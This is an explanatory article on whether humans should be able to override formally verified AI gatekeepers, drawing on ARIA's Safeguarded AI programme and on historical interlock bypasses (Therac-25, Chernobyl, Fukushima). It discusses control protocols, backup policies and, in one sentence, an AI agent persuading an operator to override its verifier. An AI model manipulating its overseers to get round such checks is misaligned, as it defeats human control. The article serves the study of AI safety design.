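# Human emergency override of formally verified AI gatekeepers

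## What is a formally verified gatekeeper, and what does it mean to override one?

A formally verified gatekeeper is a proposed safety system that stands between an artificial intelligence (AI) agent, meaning a program that takes actions on its own, and whatever the agent acts on, such as a power grid or a medical device. The gatekeeper lets an action through only if a computer can check a mathematical proof that the action stays within agreed safety limits. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that a program meets a precise description of its task, rather than only testing it on a sample of cases. Overriding a gatekeeper means ordering a particular action to go ahead after the gatekeeper has blocked it.

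Two documents from 2024 set out most of the design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, defined a family of methods that would give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed building gatekeepers with the help of the most advanced AI models and showing one at work in a real industry. It is the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. No one is known to have overridden such a gatekeeper in a real emergency, so evidence about how people use that kind of power comes mostly from older systems, including aircraft, reactors, hospital software and blockchains.

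### The parts

Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment that takes the current state and an action and returns what may happen next. The *safety specification* formally states which outcomes are acceptable, often as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The *verifier* is a program that checks whether an action, or a whole controller, meets the specification, given the world model.

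In their formal definition, a guaranteed safe system is a tuple (π, m, ψ, V) for which the verifier's result falls in a permissible set. The policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of π and m, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. People enter this definition only indirectly, as part of the world that m describes and as the ones who choose the limits in ψ, ideally by collective deliberation. The definition has no component for a person who disagrees with V in a particular case.

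The world model returns a set of probability distributions because some uncertainties, called Knightian, cannot be given usable probabilities. For example, electricity demand at six o'clock has a known distribution, but the behaviour of a particular saboteur does not. The verifier handles Knightian uncertainty by showing that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

Both documents leave the hard work of finding proofs to powerful AI systems. Nobody needs to trust these systems because they must produce a *proof certificate*, evidence for a safety claim that a small, trusted program can check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, hard to find but easy to recognise, and say a checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. Dalrymple also wants engineers to verify the checker formally.

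The guarantee need not be a full proof. The 2024 paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. A level 9 verifier, for example, gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. ARIA's thesis also accepted level 7, where estimates become correct only in the limit of unlimited computing time. An operator who overrides a level 7 gatekeeper is therefore overriding an estimate, which is much weaker than a proof.

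### From proposal to refusal

Dalrymple lists the real-time dispatch of electricity among the possible applications, without working through a case. An invented one, with invented numbers, will do.

A storm brings down one of the two power lines that supply a valley. The other line is rated for 400 megawatts, and customers who use 60 megawatts have lost power. The AI agent that runs the local grid proposes to reconnect them, which would put 460 megawatts on the remaining line for the next twenty minutes. Under the specification, the probability that the whole valley loses power can be at most one in 100,000 for any such proposal.

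The world model takes the state of the grid and the proposed switching and returns the range of possible outcomes. Demand over twenty minutes has a well-known distribution, but the model has none for wind speed, which affects how much power an overhead line can carry because wind cools the line. The model treats anything from still air to a gale as possible, so the verifier has to show that the limit holds even in still air. An AI system searches for such a proof, but the best bound it proves is one in 2,000. No certificate for the required limit reaches the proof checker, so the gatekeeper does not pass the command. Control goes to a *backup policy*, a simpler controller with stronger guarantees that takes over when verification of the main one fails. It keeps the 60 megawatts disconnected.

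A refusal of this sort means only that the gatekeeper found no proof under the limit. The action may be dangerous, or it may be safe but the search ran out of time or the model was too coarse to show it. An operator whose instruments read a cold wind of fifty kilometres an hour may have good grounds to think that the line would hold. If it would have held, the refusal was a *wrongful block*, one that leads to more harm than the blocked action would have caused. If the operator orders the reconnection and the hot line sags into a tree, blacking out the entire valley, the order was a *wrongful release*, an override that lets through an action the gatekeeper was right to block.

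In this example, the gatekeeper checks each action while the grid is running. Both 2024 documents also cover static verification, in which engineers check a complete controller before they install it. A failed check then rules out the whole controller, so there is no single blocked action to override.

### What the proof covers

The proof checker can itself be proved correct. Whether an action keeps the probability of harm under a limit, if the world behaves as the model describes, can also be settled with mathematical certainty, and this is the claim the proof checker checks.

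A proof of this kind does not establish that the world behaves as the model describes. Dalrymple says that teams of humans must audit the models before anyone can treat them as ground truth. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how model error weakens a guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the policy will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the grid agent acts every five minutes and ε is one in 10,000, the assured probability is about 97% after a day and about 42% after a month, even if the proof is flawless. This is one reason the paper favours guarantees that cover short, finite periods, with fresh verification before each renewal.

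A proof also does not show that the specification captures what people care about, so a gatekeeper with a sound proof can still be wrong. For example, if a limit on blackouts ignores the harm of losing power on a cold night, the gatekeeper can meet the limit while disconnected customers freeze.

### Five things a person can do

Discussions of human control over AI tend to conflate several acts that affect the guarantee quite differently. The table lists these acts for the valley.

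| Act | What the operator does | What can then reach the grid | What the proof still covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the AI agent | Only the backup policy's actions | The backup policy, under its own guarantee |
| Veto | Cancels an action that the gatekeeper allowed | Every certified action except that one | The remaining actions, though perhaps not a plan that needed the cancelled one |
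| Override | Orders the refused reconnection | Every certified action, plus that one | Everything except the action let through |
| Suspension | Switches the gatekeeper off for an hour | Anything the agent proposes | Nothing, until the gatekeeper is on again |
| Amendment | Raises the line's rating in the world model to 480 megawatts | Whatever the verifier can certify under the new rating | Everything, relative to the changed model |

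An override removes a restraint on the agent, whereas a kill switch, which many people picture when they hear of human control, adds one. If C is the set of actions that the verifier will certify at this moment, and a is the refused reconnection, then a stop shrinks the possible actions from C to the backup policy's smaller set, and an override enlarges them to C plus a. An operator who stops the agent by mistake therefore falls back from a capable controller to a cautious one with its own proof, while an operator who overrides by mistake puts an unproved action onto a live line.

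Restraining the agent doesn't always make the system safer, though. A grid with no controller would become unsafe as evening demand rose, and Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a moving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off. Stopping an agent is therefore only as safe as the backup that takes over. Vetoing a single step can also do harm. If the agent's certified plan includes cutting off some customers when the line overheats, an operator who cancels that step departs from the plan, and the proof no longer applies.

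Amendment looks the most orderly of the five, but it may be the least visible in a crisis. Changing 400 to 480 in the model lets the same reconnection through with a valid certificate, and the new number stays after the storm unless somebody changes it back. An amendment can also tighten a limit.

Many of these ideas already have names in older industries. An *interlock* is a device that prevents a machine from operating unless a safety condition holds, such as a microwave's door being closed. Hospital prescribing software has *hard stops*, which the user cannot bypass, and *soft stops*, which are warnings the user can dismiss. *Break-glass access* is emergency access outside the normal rules, provided that the system logs it and someone reviews it. A checking system *fails closed* if it blocks everything when it breaks down, and *fails open* if it allows everything.

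### What the proposals provide

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) suggest monitoring an AI system as it runs and disabling it if there are signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup system to bring it to a safe state. They would also let a system run for a fixed period, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They list remote kill switches among the measures that could be feasible even if the more ambitious plans fail. In their example of a self-driving car, the full specification applies in a defined set of driving scenarios, and a smaller core of safety rules applies outside them. Designers write this relaxation of the rules in advance, so no one has to order it while the car is operating.

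Dalrymple adds the backup policy described above, which trades performance for a guarantee that covers a wider variety of situations. In his thesis, he also plans version control for world models and specifications, so that people can change them and track each change, and an interface for writing new specifications when the old ones are inadequate.

Neither document provides for an operator override. The paper's requirement that "any output must be approved by the verifier" suggests that operators cannot override it. In the older vocabulary, the paper describes a hard stop that apparently fails closed, with a backup policy to soften the consequences.

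The closest thing to a human power of decision is in the part of ARIA's first thesis called sociotechnical integration. Researchers would develop processes through which diverse groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risks and use the computed safety guarantees to make go/no-go decisions about "any new deployment, release, or publication". These decisions concern whole systems before use. Dalrymple does not say whether stakeholders could approve a system that had failed verification, and a deliberating group is poorly suited to a choice that an operator has to make within minutes. An override may have been left out deliberately, because an agent could get around the verifier by persuading an operator to use it. But neither document makes this argument, and it seems just as likely that they were not written with emergencies in mind.

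### Where the programme stands now

ARIA has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand, which had £18 million to develop the AI techniques that a gatekeeper needs. New models had repeatedly been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that many of those techniques would arrive soon without ARIA's money. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of critical infrastructure.

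ARIA then scaled back its plan to try gatekeepers on physical systems. According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, the agency will not hold the planned second funding round for applications that combine software with physical equipment, though first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. The second round was the most likely source of a working gatekeeper for something like the valley's grid.

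Besides budgets, the reasons include fading hope of international agreement. The first thesis aimed for a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple reckoned that rival developers could rationally agree to this path if it took under fifteen years and kept more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. By the second thesis, of May 2026, his successor Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". She moved the programme towards making society more resilient through verified software, hardware and infrastructure, with cybersecurity first. ARIA has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. Its current call, on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked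 proofs, and a separate team will then attack that software.

The override question is less pressing for verified software because the proof is about the program itself and engineers finish it before deployment, so no operator has to decide at short notice what to do when a proof is missing. Ammann still includes the gatekeeper as one possible application, with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified, and energy dispatch remains one of her example domains. She leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme ends. Her thesis doesn't include an operator override either, but she lists accountability and contestability, the ability of people to challenge what such systems do, among the problems that still need institutional mechanisms.

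## When can a gatekeeper with a sound proof be wrong to block?

As the valley's refused reconnection showed, a missing proof does not mean an action is dangerous. Suppose an action causes harm with true probability p, and the specification allows at most L. A sound verifier produces a bound B that is never smaller than p. If B is below L, so is p, and the gatekeeper can pass the action. If B is above L, p could still be anywhere from zero to B. In the valley, the best bound was one in 2,000. The true risk could have been that high or as low as one in a million, and the gatekeeper would have blocked the command either way.

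Showing that the reconnection was dangerous would take a different proof, one that puts p above L. The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this because their verifier returns a set of values rather than a single number. If that set runs from one in a million to one in 2,000, it includes the valley's limit of one in 100,000, so the result doesn't show whether the risk is above or below the limit. An operator considering an override would want to know this. Dalrymple plans for software that returns counterexamples or informative error messages when an AI system submits an invalid proof. In the valley, a counterexample would be a specific pattern of wind and demand in which the line fails, which an operator could also learn from.

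Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, describe the same asymmetry in cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are machines controlled by software, such as drones. Their "decision module", which works much like a gatekeeper, checks plans from an unverified controller and always keeps one safe plan in reserve. They call the module *correct* if it accepts only plans that keep the system safe forever, and *optimal* if it also accepts every such plan. A module that rejects everything is therefore correct, which is why they write that "achieving only safety is trivial". They also prove that if the module and the planner behind it are both optimal, a main controller that never steers into an unrecoverable state always keeps control. In practice, neither part is likely to be optimal, so some safe actions will be blocked.

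Even an optimal module is limited by how well it describes the world and safety. A gatekeeper can wrongly block an action for four reasons: the search for a proof runs out of time, the world model or a sensor reading is wrong, the specification leaves out something that matters, or the checking system itself breaks down.

### No proof found in time

A gatekeeper that checks actions as they happen has to finish each check before it is too late to act. Mehmood and colleagues' module simulates the result of a plan if the system is deterministic, and otherwise computes every state the system might reach. If that computation takes too long, the module abandons it and follows the reserve plan, even though the new plan may have been safe. How often this happens depends on the speed of the reachability calculations, which the paper describes as an active area of research.

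Some safe actions have no proof relative to the model, so more computing time won't always help. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to over-approximate an action's possible effects, including some that can't happen rather than missing one that can. For human behaviour, they suggest listing the things each person might do and having the verifier check the specification against every combination. To pass a pedestrian on the pavement, a self-driving car would then need a proof covering the case in which the pedestrian jumps into the road. If the list is long enough, the car can never pass anyone. This caution makes the guarantee sound, but it also causes wrongful blocks.

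The crash of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 flying from Frankfurt to Warsaw on 14 September 1993, shows that waiting for evidence can be dangerous. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw published the official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), and the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* give the sequence of events. The control tower warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, which another Lufthansa flight had just reported. The pilot approached faster than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched down so lightly that the left landing gear did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift) and the thrust reversers therefore deployed about nine seconds late.

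An aircraft rolling at 250 kilometres an hour covers more than 600 metres in nine seconds. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* describes how the A320 ran off the end of the runway in a thunderstorm, went over an earth bank and stopped on the far side. Two of the 70 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993*.

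The interlock existed for a good reason, since spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. The computer held them back until it had evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, and that evidence came too late. The model behind the rule could equally be blamed, because it treated a compressed landing gear leg as the sign of a landing, so the four causes overlap somewhat. The A320's computer resembled a gatekeeper in that it withheld an action until it had positive evidence, while the danger of waiting grew. However, it only checked fixed conditions and did not search for a proof.

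Ladkin translated the flight crew manual's description of A320 braking into a formal notation, which helped him find ambiguities and gaps. Even pilots who had studied the manual closely might not have been able to work out when the brakes would respond. Operators would find it harder still to understand a gatekeeper's refusal, because the reasons could run to thousands of lines of failed proof.

### A wrong world model or sensor reading

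A model error can make the gatekeeper too permissive or too strict. If the model rates the valley's line at 480 megawatts when it can carry only 400, the gatekeeper allows a dangerous reconnection. If the model rates the line at 400 when it can carry 480, the gatekeeper blocks a safe one.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, gives a lower bound on the probability that a proven specification holds in the real world after n steps, where ε is the maximum probability of model error per step. If ε is 0.1%, the bound is about 99% after ten steps, 90% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. The proof therefore gives less assurance over longer runs, but the actual probability of failure after 1,000 steps may be lower than 63%, because many model errors do no harm and an agent can behave safely without any proof that it will.

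The formula assumes that the model has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. If the only possible mistake is one that is either present throughout or absent throughout, such as a wrong line rating, the chance that the model is ever wrong is still 0.1%, and confidence after 1,000 steps remains at 99.9%. At the opposite extreme, an error at one step rules out errors at all the others, so the 1,000 separate chances add up to a certainty that the model fails somewhere, and the floor drops to zero. A figure for ε is therefore of little use without some knowledge of how the model tends to go wrong.

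Allowing for model error makes a gatekeeper refuse more often. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a designer who wants at least 99% confidence can authorise only ten steps before the verifier must start again with fresh measurements. If the authorisation runs out halfway through a twenty-step switching sequence and the new proof is late, the gatekeeper will interrupt the sequence. The shorter horizon reduces the risk of acting on a stale proof, but it gives the gatekeeper more opportunities to block something safe.

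Even with a perfect model, a gatekeeper can give the wrong answer if its sensor data is false. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when one of its three air-data units began to send false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers had a filter for bad values, but some spikes got through. The computers responded as if the wing were close to stalling and pushed the nose down sharply, then did so again a few minutes later. People who weren't wearing seat belts were thrown against the ceiling. Nobody died, but more than 100 people were injured, about a dozen of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

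The dive was an unwanted action rather than a refusal, so it is only indirectly comparable to a wrongful block. A gatekeeper with the same false data would have rejected the pilots' or the agent's ordinary commands as unsafe and passed control to the backup policy. If the backup used the same air-data unit, it would have flown the same dive with a valid certificate.

Engineers try to guard against this. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A failed navigation unit could lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the terrain. The suggested defences include checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range, and Auto GCAS does not act if a subsystem it relies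 on has failed. Such checks help, but the A330 also had a filter, and its designers had not anticipated that pattern of spikes.

### A specification that omits what matters

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0 to level 7, and only level 7 completely covers everything that humans might want in all contexts. Any specification below that level leaves something out, possibly the harm caused by blocking an action. Some proposed rules are also deliberately broader than necessary, such as the paper's example of requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. An agent that met this requirement might well be safe, but a gatekeeper enforcing it would have to block almost everything useful.

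In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple suggests that a specification might cap the probability that the AI harms somebody who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing. Let H₁ be the event that a person comes to harm if the AI acts, and H₀ the event that the same person comes to harm if it does nothing. The rule is then P(H₁ and not H₀) ≤ L, where L is the cap. This rule has a subtler omission, because it doesn't count harm that the AI fails to prevent.

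Suppose the storm over the valley gets worse and the remaining line is close to failing. The agent proposes cutting power to one district to relieve it. The cut has a 0.5% risk of killing someone who would otherwise have been fine, perhaps a person who depends on an electric ventilator at home, but it would remove a 20% risk of a deadly blackout across the whole valley. If the limit is 0.1%, the gatekeeper blocks the cut. Doing nothing always passes because it scores zero, although it is about forty times as dangerous.

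The result depends on how the specification counts harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition under which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. By this definition, doing nothing can also cause harm, since cutting the district would have saved people. A third option is to compare the total risk of acting with that of doing nothing.

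| What counts against the 0.1% limit | Doing nothing | Cutting the district | What the gatekeeper allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the AI adds | 0% | 0.5% | Doing nothing |
| Harm from any choice with a better alternative | 20% | 0.5% | Neither |
| Increase in total risk over doing nothing | 0 points | −19.5 points | Both |

Under the middle row, the gatekeeper can no longer approve anything, including inaction, so it would need a further rule for choosing among options that all exceed the limit. The last row gives the right decision for the valley, but it would also permit an agent to harm some people whenever its model forecasts greater harm to others. No proof covers the world model that produces this forecast, so the forecast could be wrong, or an ambitious agent could exploit it. This seems a good reason to count added harm more heavily in general. Dalrymple also wanted specifications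 within the programme to concentrate on harm that the system itself might cause. In this storm, though, counting added harm more heavily leads to the wrong decision.

Designers can reduce the problem by writing exceptions in advance. An F-16 has to approach the ground to land, so its collision-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is required not to activate during landing. It also stays off during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when the nose is pitched too far above the direction of flight. Its top-level requirements are, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance.

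The landing exception was easy to foresee because every flight ends in a landing. The choice between one district and an entire valley may come up once in a decade, and in a form that no one has written down. Dalrymple's thesis points to decision rules based on regret as a possible remedy. These rules compare each action with the best one available, so doing nothing in the valley would carry a large regret. But they can only help with harms that somebody has thought to list.

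### Failure of the checking system

A gatekeeper depends on power, communications, sensors and computers, and an emergency can disable any of these. If the checker stops working, the system falls back on a default, and blocking every action (failing closed) can be more dangerous than allowing them.

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had an isolation condenser, a device that could cool the reactor after shutdown without pumps. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes inside a large tank of water, condensed and flowed back down by gravity. A break in those pipes would have let radioactive steam escape, so a detection circuit closed the condenser's valves if it detected a break. The designers had the circuit treat a loss of its own control power as a sign of a break.

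On 11 March 2011, the tsunami that followed a large earthquake flooded the plant's electrical equipment. As the control power failed, the circuit signalled the valves to close. The automatic closure was only one cause of what followed. Operators had shut off the condenser shortly before the wave arrived, as a routine step to limit how fast the reactor cooled, and afterwards they had no working instruments to show whether the valves were open. Managers in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that the condenser was running. The fuel melted, and the next day a hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building and injured several workers. It isn't possible to say how much of the harm the valves caused, because two other reactors also melted down and the accident as a whole drove well over 100,000 people from their homes.

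The closing rule made sense for a pipe break, when closed valves would have kept radioactive steam inside. But a loss of power was poor evidence of a break, and in a reactor without any other cooling, closing the valves was the worse error. The specification was also at fault, because it covered the dangers of open valves but not those of closed ones. The parallel with an AI gatekeeper is fairly close, since its designers will have to decide what the system should do when the checker stops working.

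Auto GCAS fails open, leaving the aircraft to the pilot if a supporting subsystem breaks down. This works because a trained person was already flying the aircraft, whereas a gatekeeper that failed open would leave an unverified AI agent in control, which it was built to prevent. There is therefore a strong case for AI gatekeepers to fail closed, but designers who accept it also accept the problem seen with the condenser, that a system can block a necessary action because part of it has broken down.

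Mehmood and colleagues suggest applying a default command if a controller sends nothing within a time limit, and running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that a crash can't spread to the checker. These measures offer some protection, but neither helps when the emergency disables the checker's own power supply or sensors.

This may become a practical problem in computer networks before it does in power grids. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that diagnose and repair networks and cloud services. In its framework, each level of autonomy comes with gates that the agent cannot bypass, such as policy checks, human approvals and gradual rollout. In its running example, an online service slows down after a routine software update, and the agent might propose reversing part of the change but has to pass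 the gates before doing so. If the gates run on the same network that has failed, the agent may be unable to get its repair checked. These gates mostly fall well short of formal proof, but a repair would depend in the same way on a formally verified gate that the fault had disabled. The survey finds much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations than for those that only read and diagnose, so there is little experience yet of how often this will happen.

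### Does a backup policy remove the need for an override?

A natural reply is that no one has to override the gatekeeper to run an unproved action, because after every refusal control passes to a policy already known to be safe. On this view, an operator who wants to override it is probably just impatient.

Mehmood and colleagues prove a strong version of this claim. If the system starts with a plan that will keep it safe forever, and the decision module replaces that plan only with another such plan, then by induction the module always has a safe plan, and the system stays safe whatever the other controllers do. In their simulation of fifteen F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying alone caused a collision. With the module in place, the aircraft kept 1,500 feet apart and settled into something like a roundabout.

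Hobbs and colleagues describe a real flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which an F-16 student lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, a single manoeuvre that engineers had verified in advance, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

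The theorem's conditions match the four causes. It handles a late proof very well, since the stored plan simply continues. It can also handle a broken checker, if the stored plan can run without whatever broke. It doesn't protect against a wrong model, because the module used the same model to judge the stored plan, and Mehmood and colleagues assume that model is accurate. It also doesn't protect against a poor specification, since "safe" in the theorem means only that the system stays within the constraints someone wrote down. In the valley, a backup policy of leaving the district connected meets the added-harm limit but leaves everyone with a 20% risk of a deadly blackout.

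#### Where a safe resting state exists

Control engineers use the idea of a *safe set* to decide whether a backup will be good enough. A state is in the safe set only if some available control will keep the system within the rules from then on. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish this set from the larger set of states that break no rule at the moment. A car moving at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall breaks no rule until it hits the wall, but it is already outside the safe set because no driver could stop it in time.

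The car can stop before the wall if v² ≤ 2ad, where v is its speed, a is its maximum braking deceleration and d is its distance from the wall. At 100 miles an hour, with good brakes (8 metres per second squared), it needs about 125 metres. A gatekeeper that brakes at this limit will always prevent the crash, and one that brakes much earlier will produce wrongful blocks.

The designers of Auto GCAS measured where that boundary should be for people. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They had reason to be strict, since one pilot said a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

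If the safe set includes a state in which the system can stop, the backup reply mostly succeeds. A driverless car can pull over, and a drone can land at the nearest emergency site. Hobbs and colleagues make a similar point about lifts, where needless refusals to close the doors are tolerable because passengers can almost always take the stairs. In these cases a wrongful block only causes a delay, and it's hard to see why anyone should accept the risk of an override to avoid that.

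Even then, the resting state is safe only as the specification defines safety. A car that pulls over in the path of a wildfire is at rest and has broken no traffic rules, but it is in serious danger. If the world model doesn't include fire, the backup policy will keep the car there.

#### Where none does

Some systems can't stop. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup is usually to circle in clear air. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a fast-moving swarm could fly in circles that don't intersect "to allow time for human intervention". This backup gives a person time to solve the problem, but that person is still needed. It also lasts only as long as the fuel. In a spacecraft example, Hobbs and colleagues account for this limit by making remaining fuel part of the state and using an orbit that needs no thrust as the backup. Their model allows a spacecraft to stay in such an orbit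 indefinitely, but an aeroplane has no equivalent.

A reactor can't reach a resting state just by shutting down, because its fuel keeps producing heat. The isolation condenser's valves closed, which would have been safe if a pipe had been leaking but was safe for the fuel only briefly. The valley's disconnected customers are also safe only for a limited time on a cold night, because their houses lose heat and the batteries in medical devices run down.

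For such systems, the need for an override depends on whether the backup remains acceptable until engineers can fix the cause of the refusal. Suppose engineers need two hours to measure the line, correct its rating in the world model and rerun the verifier. If the disconnected houses will stay warm for six hours, nobody needs an override. If the district contains a hospital whose generator has fuel for forty minutes, the operator must still choose between an unproved reconnection and a certain loss of power at the hospital. Whether operators judge such cases well is a separate question.

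The gatekeeper also runs into difficulty if the system is already outside the safe set. The theorem assumes a safe start, and a storm worse than anything in the world model could leave the grid in a state from which every action, including the backup, exceeds the limit. The verifier can't certify any of them, so the gatekeeper has no basis for choosing the least bad. Ranked rules, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, partly solve this because the car can break a minor rule to keep a major one. Ranking would probably work best in driving, where people have long experience of which rules matter most, and less well in an unprecedented crisis.

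Auto GCAS has one of the better records of any automatic backup, and its requirements still let the pilot interrupt a recovery and turn the system off. This is some evidence that a good backup can coexist with a human override, but it is weaker evidence for overriding a gatekeeper, because a trained person takes over the aircraft when an F-16 pilot switches off Auto GCAS, whereas suspending a gatekeeper leaves the AI agent in charge.

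## What happened when people bypassed safety interlocks?

One pilot warned that a single false recovery would lead F-16 crews to switch off Auto GCAS. People in many other settings also bypass interlocks and warnings constantly, and usually nothing happens. Investigators have studied some of the exceptions closely, and five of them, from a cancer clinic to a trading desk, show how a bypass comes to seem reasonable. None involved a formal proof, and because all five ended badly, they don't show how often a bypass goes wrong. The Warsaw landing had the opposite problem, since the crew could not override a protection in time.

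### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. The machine could fire a beam of electrons at the patient or convert the beam into X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current because a metal filter absorbed most of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a massive overdose.

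The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to prevent this. The most important bypass was AECL's decision, made years before anyone was hurt, not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and to rely more on software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the company's 1983 safety analysis, which assumed that testing had dealt with programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification.

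Operators then got used to dismissing the warnings that remained. Some faults required a complete reset, but others only paused the machine, and the operator could press "P" to proceed up to five times. Messages such as "Malfunction 54" were cryptic, and the manual didn't explain them. A therapist at one clinic reported that the machine produced about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Another operator testified that her training had left her believing it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

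On 26 July 1985, a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, paused five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" after this and each later pause, until the machine suspended treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. She died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement.

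The following March, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, corrected it to "e" for electrons and started the beam. She typed fast, and quick corrections triggered a software fault that nobody had yet found. The patient received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second. The console showed Malfunction 54 and, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, a dose far below the one she had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam came on again as the patient was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months later, and another patient in Tyler died after the same fault occurred in April.

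If the operator at Tyler had obeyed the pause, the patient would have been spared the second beam but not the first. A hardware interlock might have prevented both. The Therac-20 provides unusually good evidence for this because it had the same software fault. At the University of Chicago, new students sometimes blew the fuses on a Therac-20 three times a week by editing their entries in odd ways, but they harmed nobody because separate circuits kept the beam off.

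Canadian regulators had asked AECL in November 1985 to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, so that operators could no longer proceed. AECL cut the number of retries from five to three. In February 1987, after a sixth overdose, U.S. and Canadian regulators had hospitals stop routine use of the machine. Leveson and Turner describe the hardware AECL then added, including a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse and an independent check on the turntable. They advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Thirty years later, Leveson noted in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

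### Chernobyl: bypasses that the rules allowed

On 25 April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant began preparing to test how the unit would power its own equipment if it lost outside electricity. Operators could disable some safety systems by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the operating procedures permitted this in some circumstances.

At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts said the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this at first, but revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, which concluded that several of the alleged violations had been allowed.

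The emergency core cooling system, which supplies water if the reactor loses its coolant, was off for the last 11 hours. The approved test procedure called for this, and the Chief Engineer had authorised it. Operators also blocked a trip (an automatic shutdown) that would have stopped the reactor when both turbines stopped. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they wanted to be able to repeat the test. Normal procedures required them to block this trip at such low power anyway. They did technically violate procedure by failing to reset a trip for low water in the steam drums, but a second level of protection stayed in place.

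According to the IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, managers had sent the plan to the government regulator in January and took the lack of a reply as approval. The IChemE article calls the disabling of backup systems an extraordinary violation, while the IAEA's advisers found that most of it complied with the plant's own rules. Both judgements can be right if the rules were poor.

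None of these bypasses seems to have caused the explosion. The advisers believed that the missing cooling system made no difference, and that leaving the turbine trip on might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, a difference Nuclear Engineering International puts at 39 seconds. The most important rule had no interlock. Operators were supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but nothing stopped the reactor automatically when this margin fell too low. A later calculation put it at 8. The computer that calculated the margin for operators was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes per reading.

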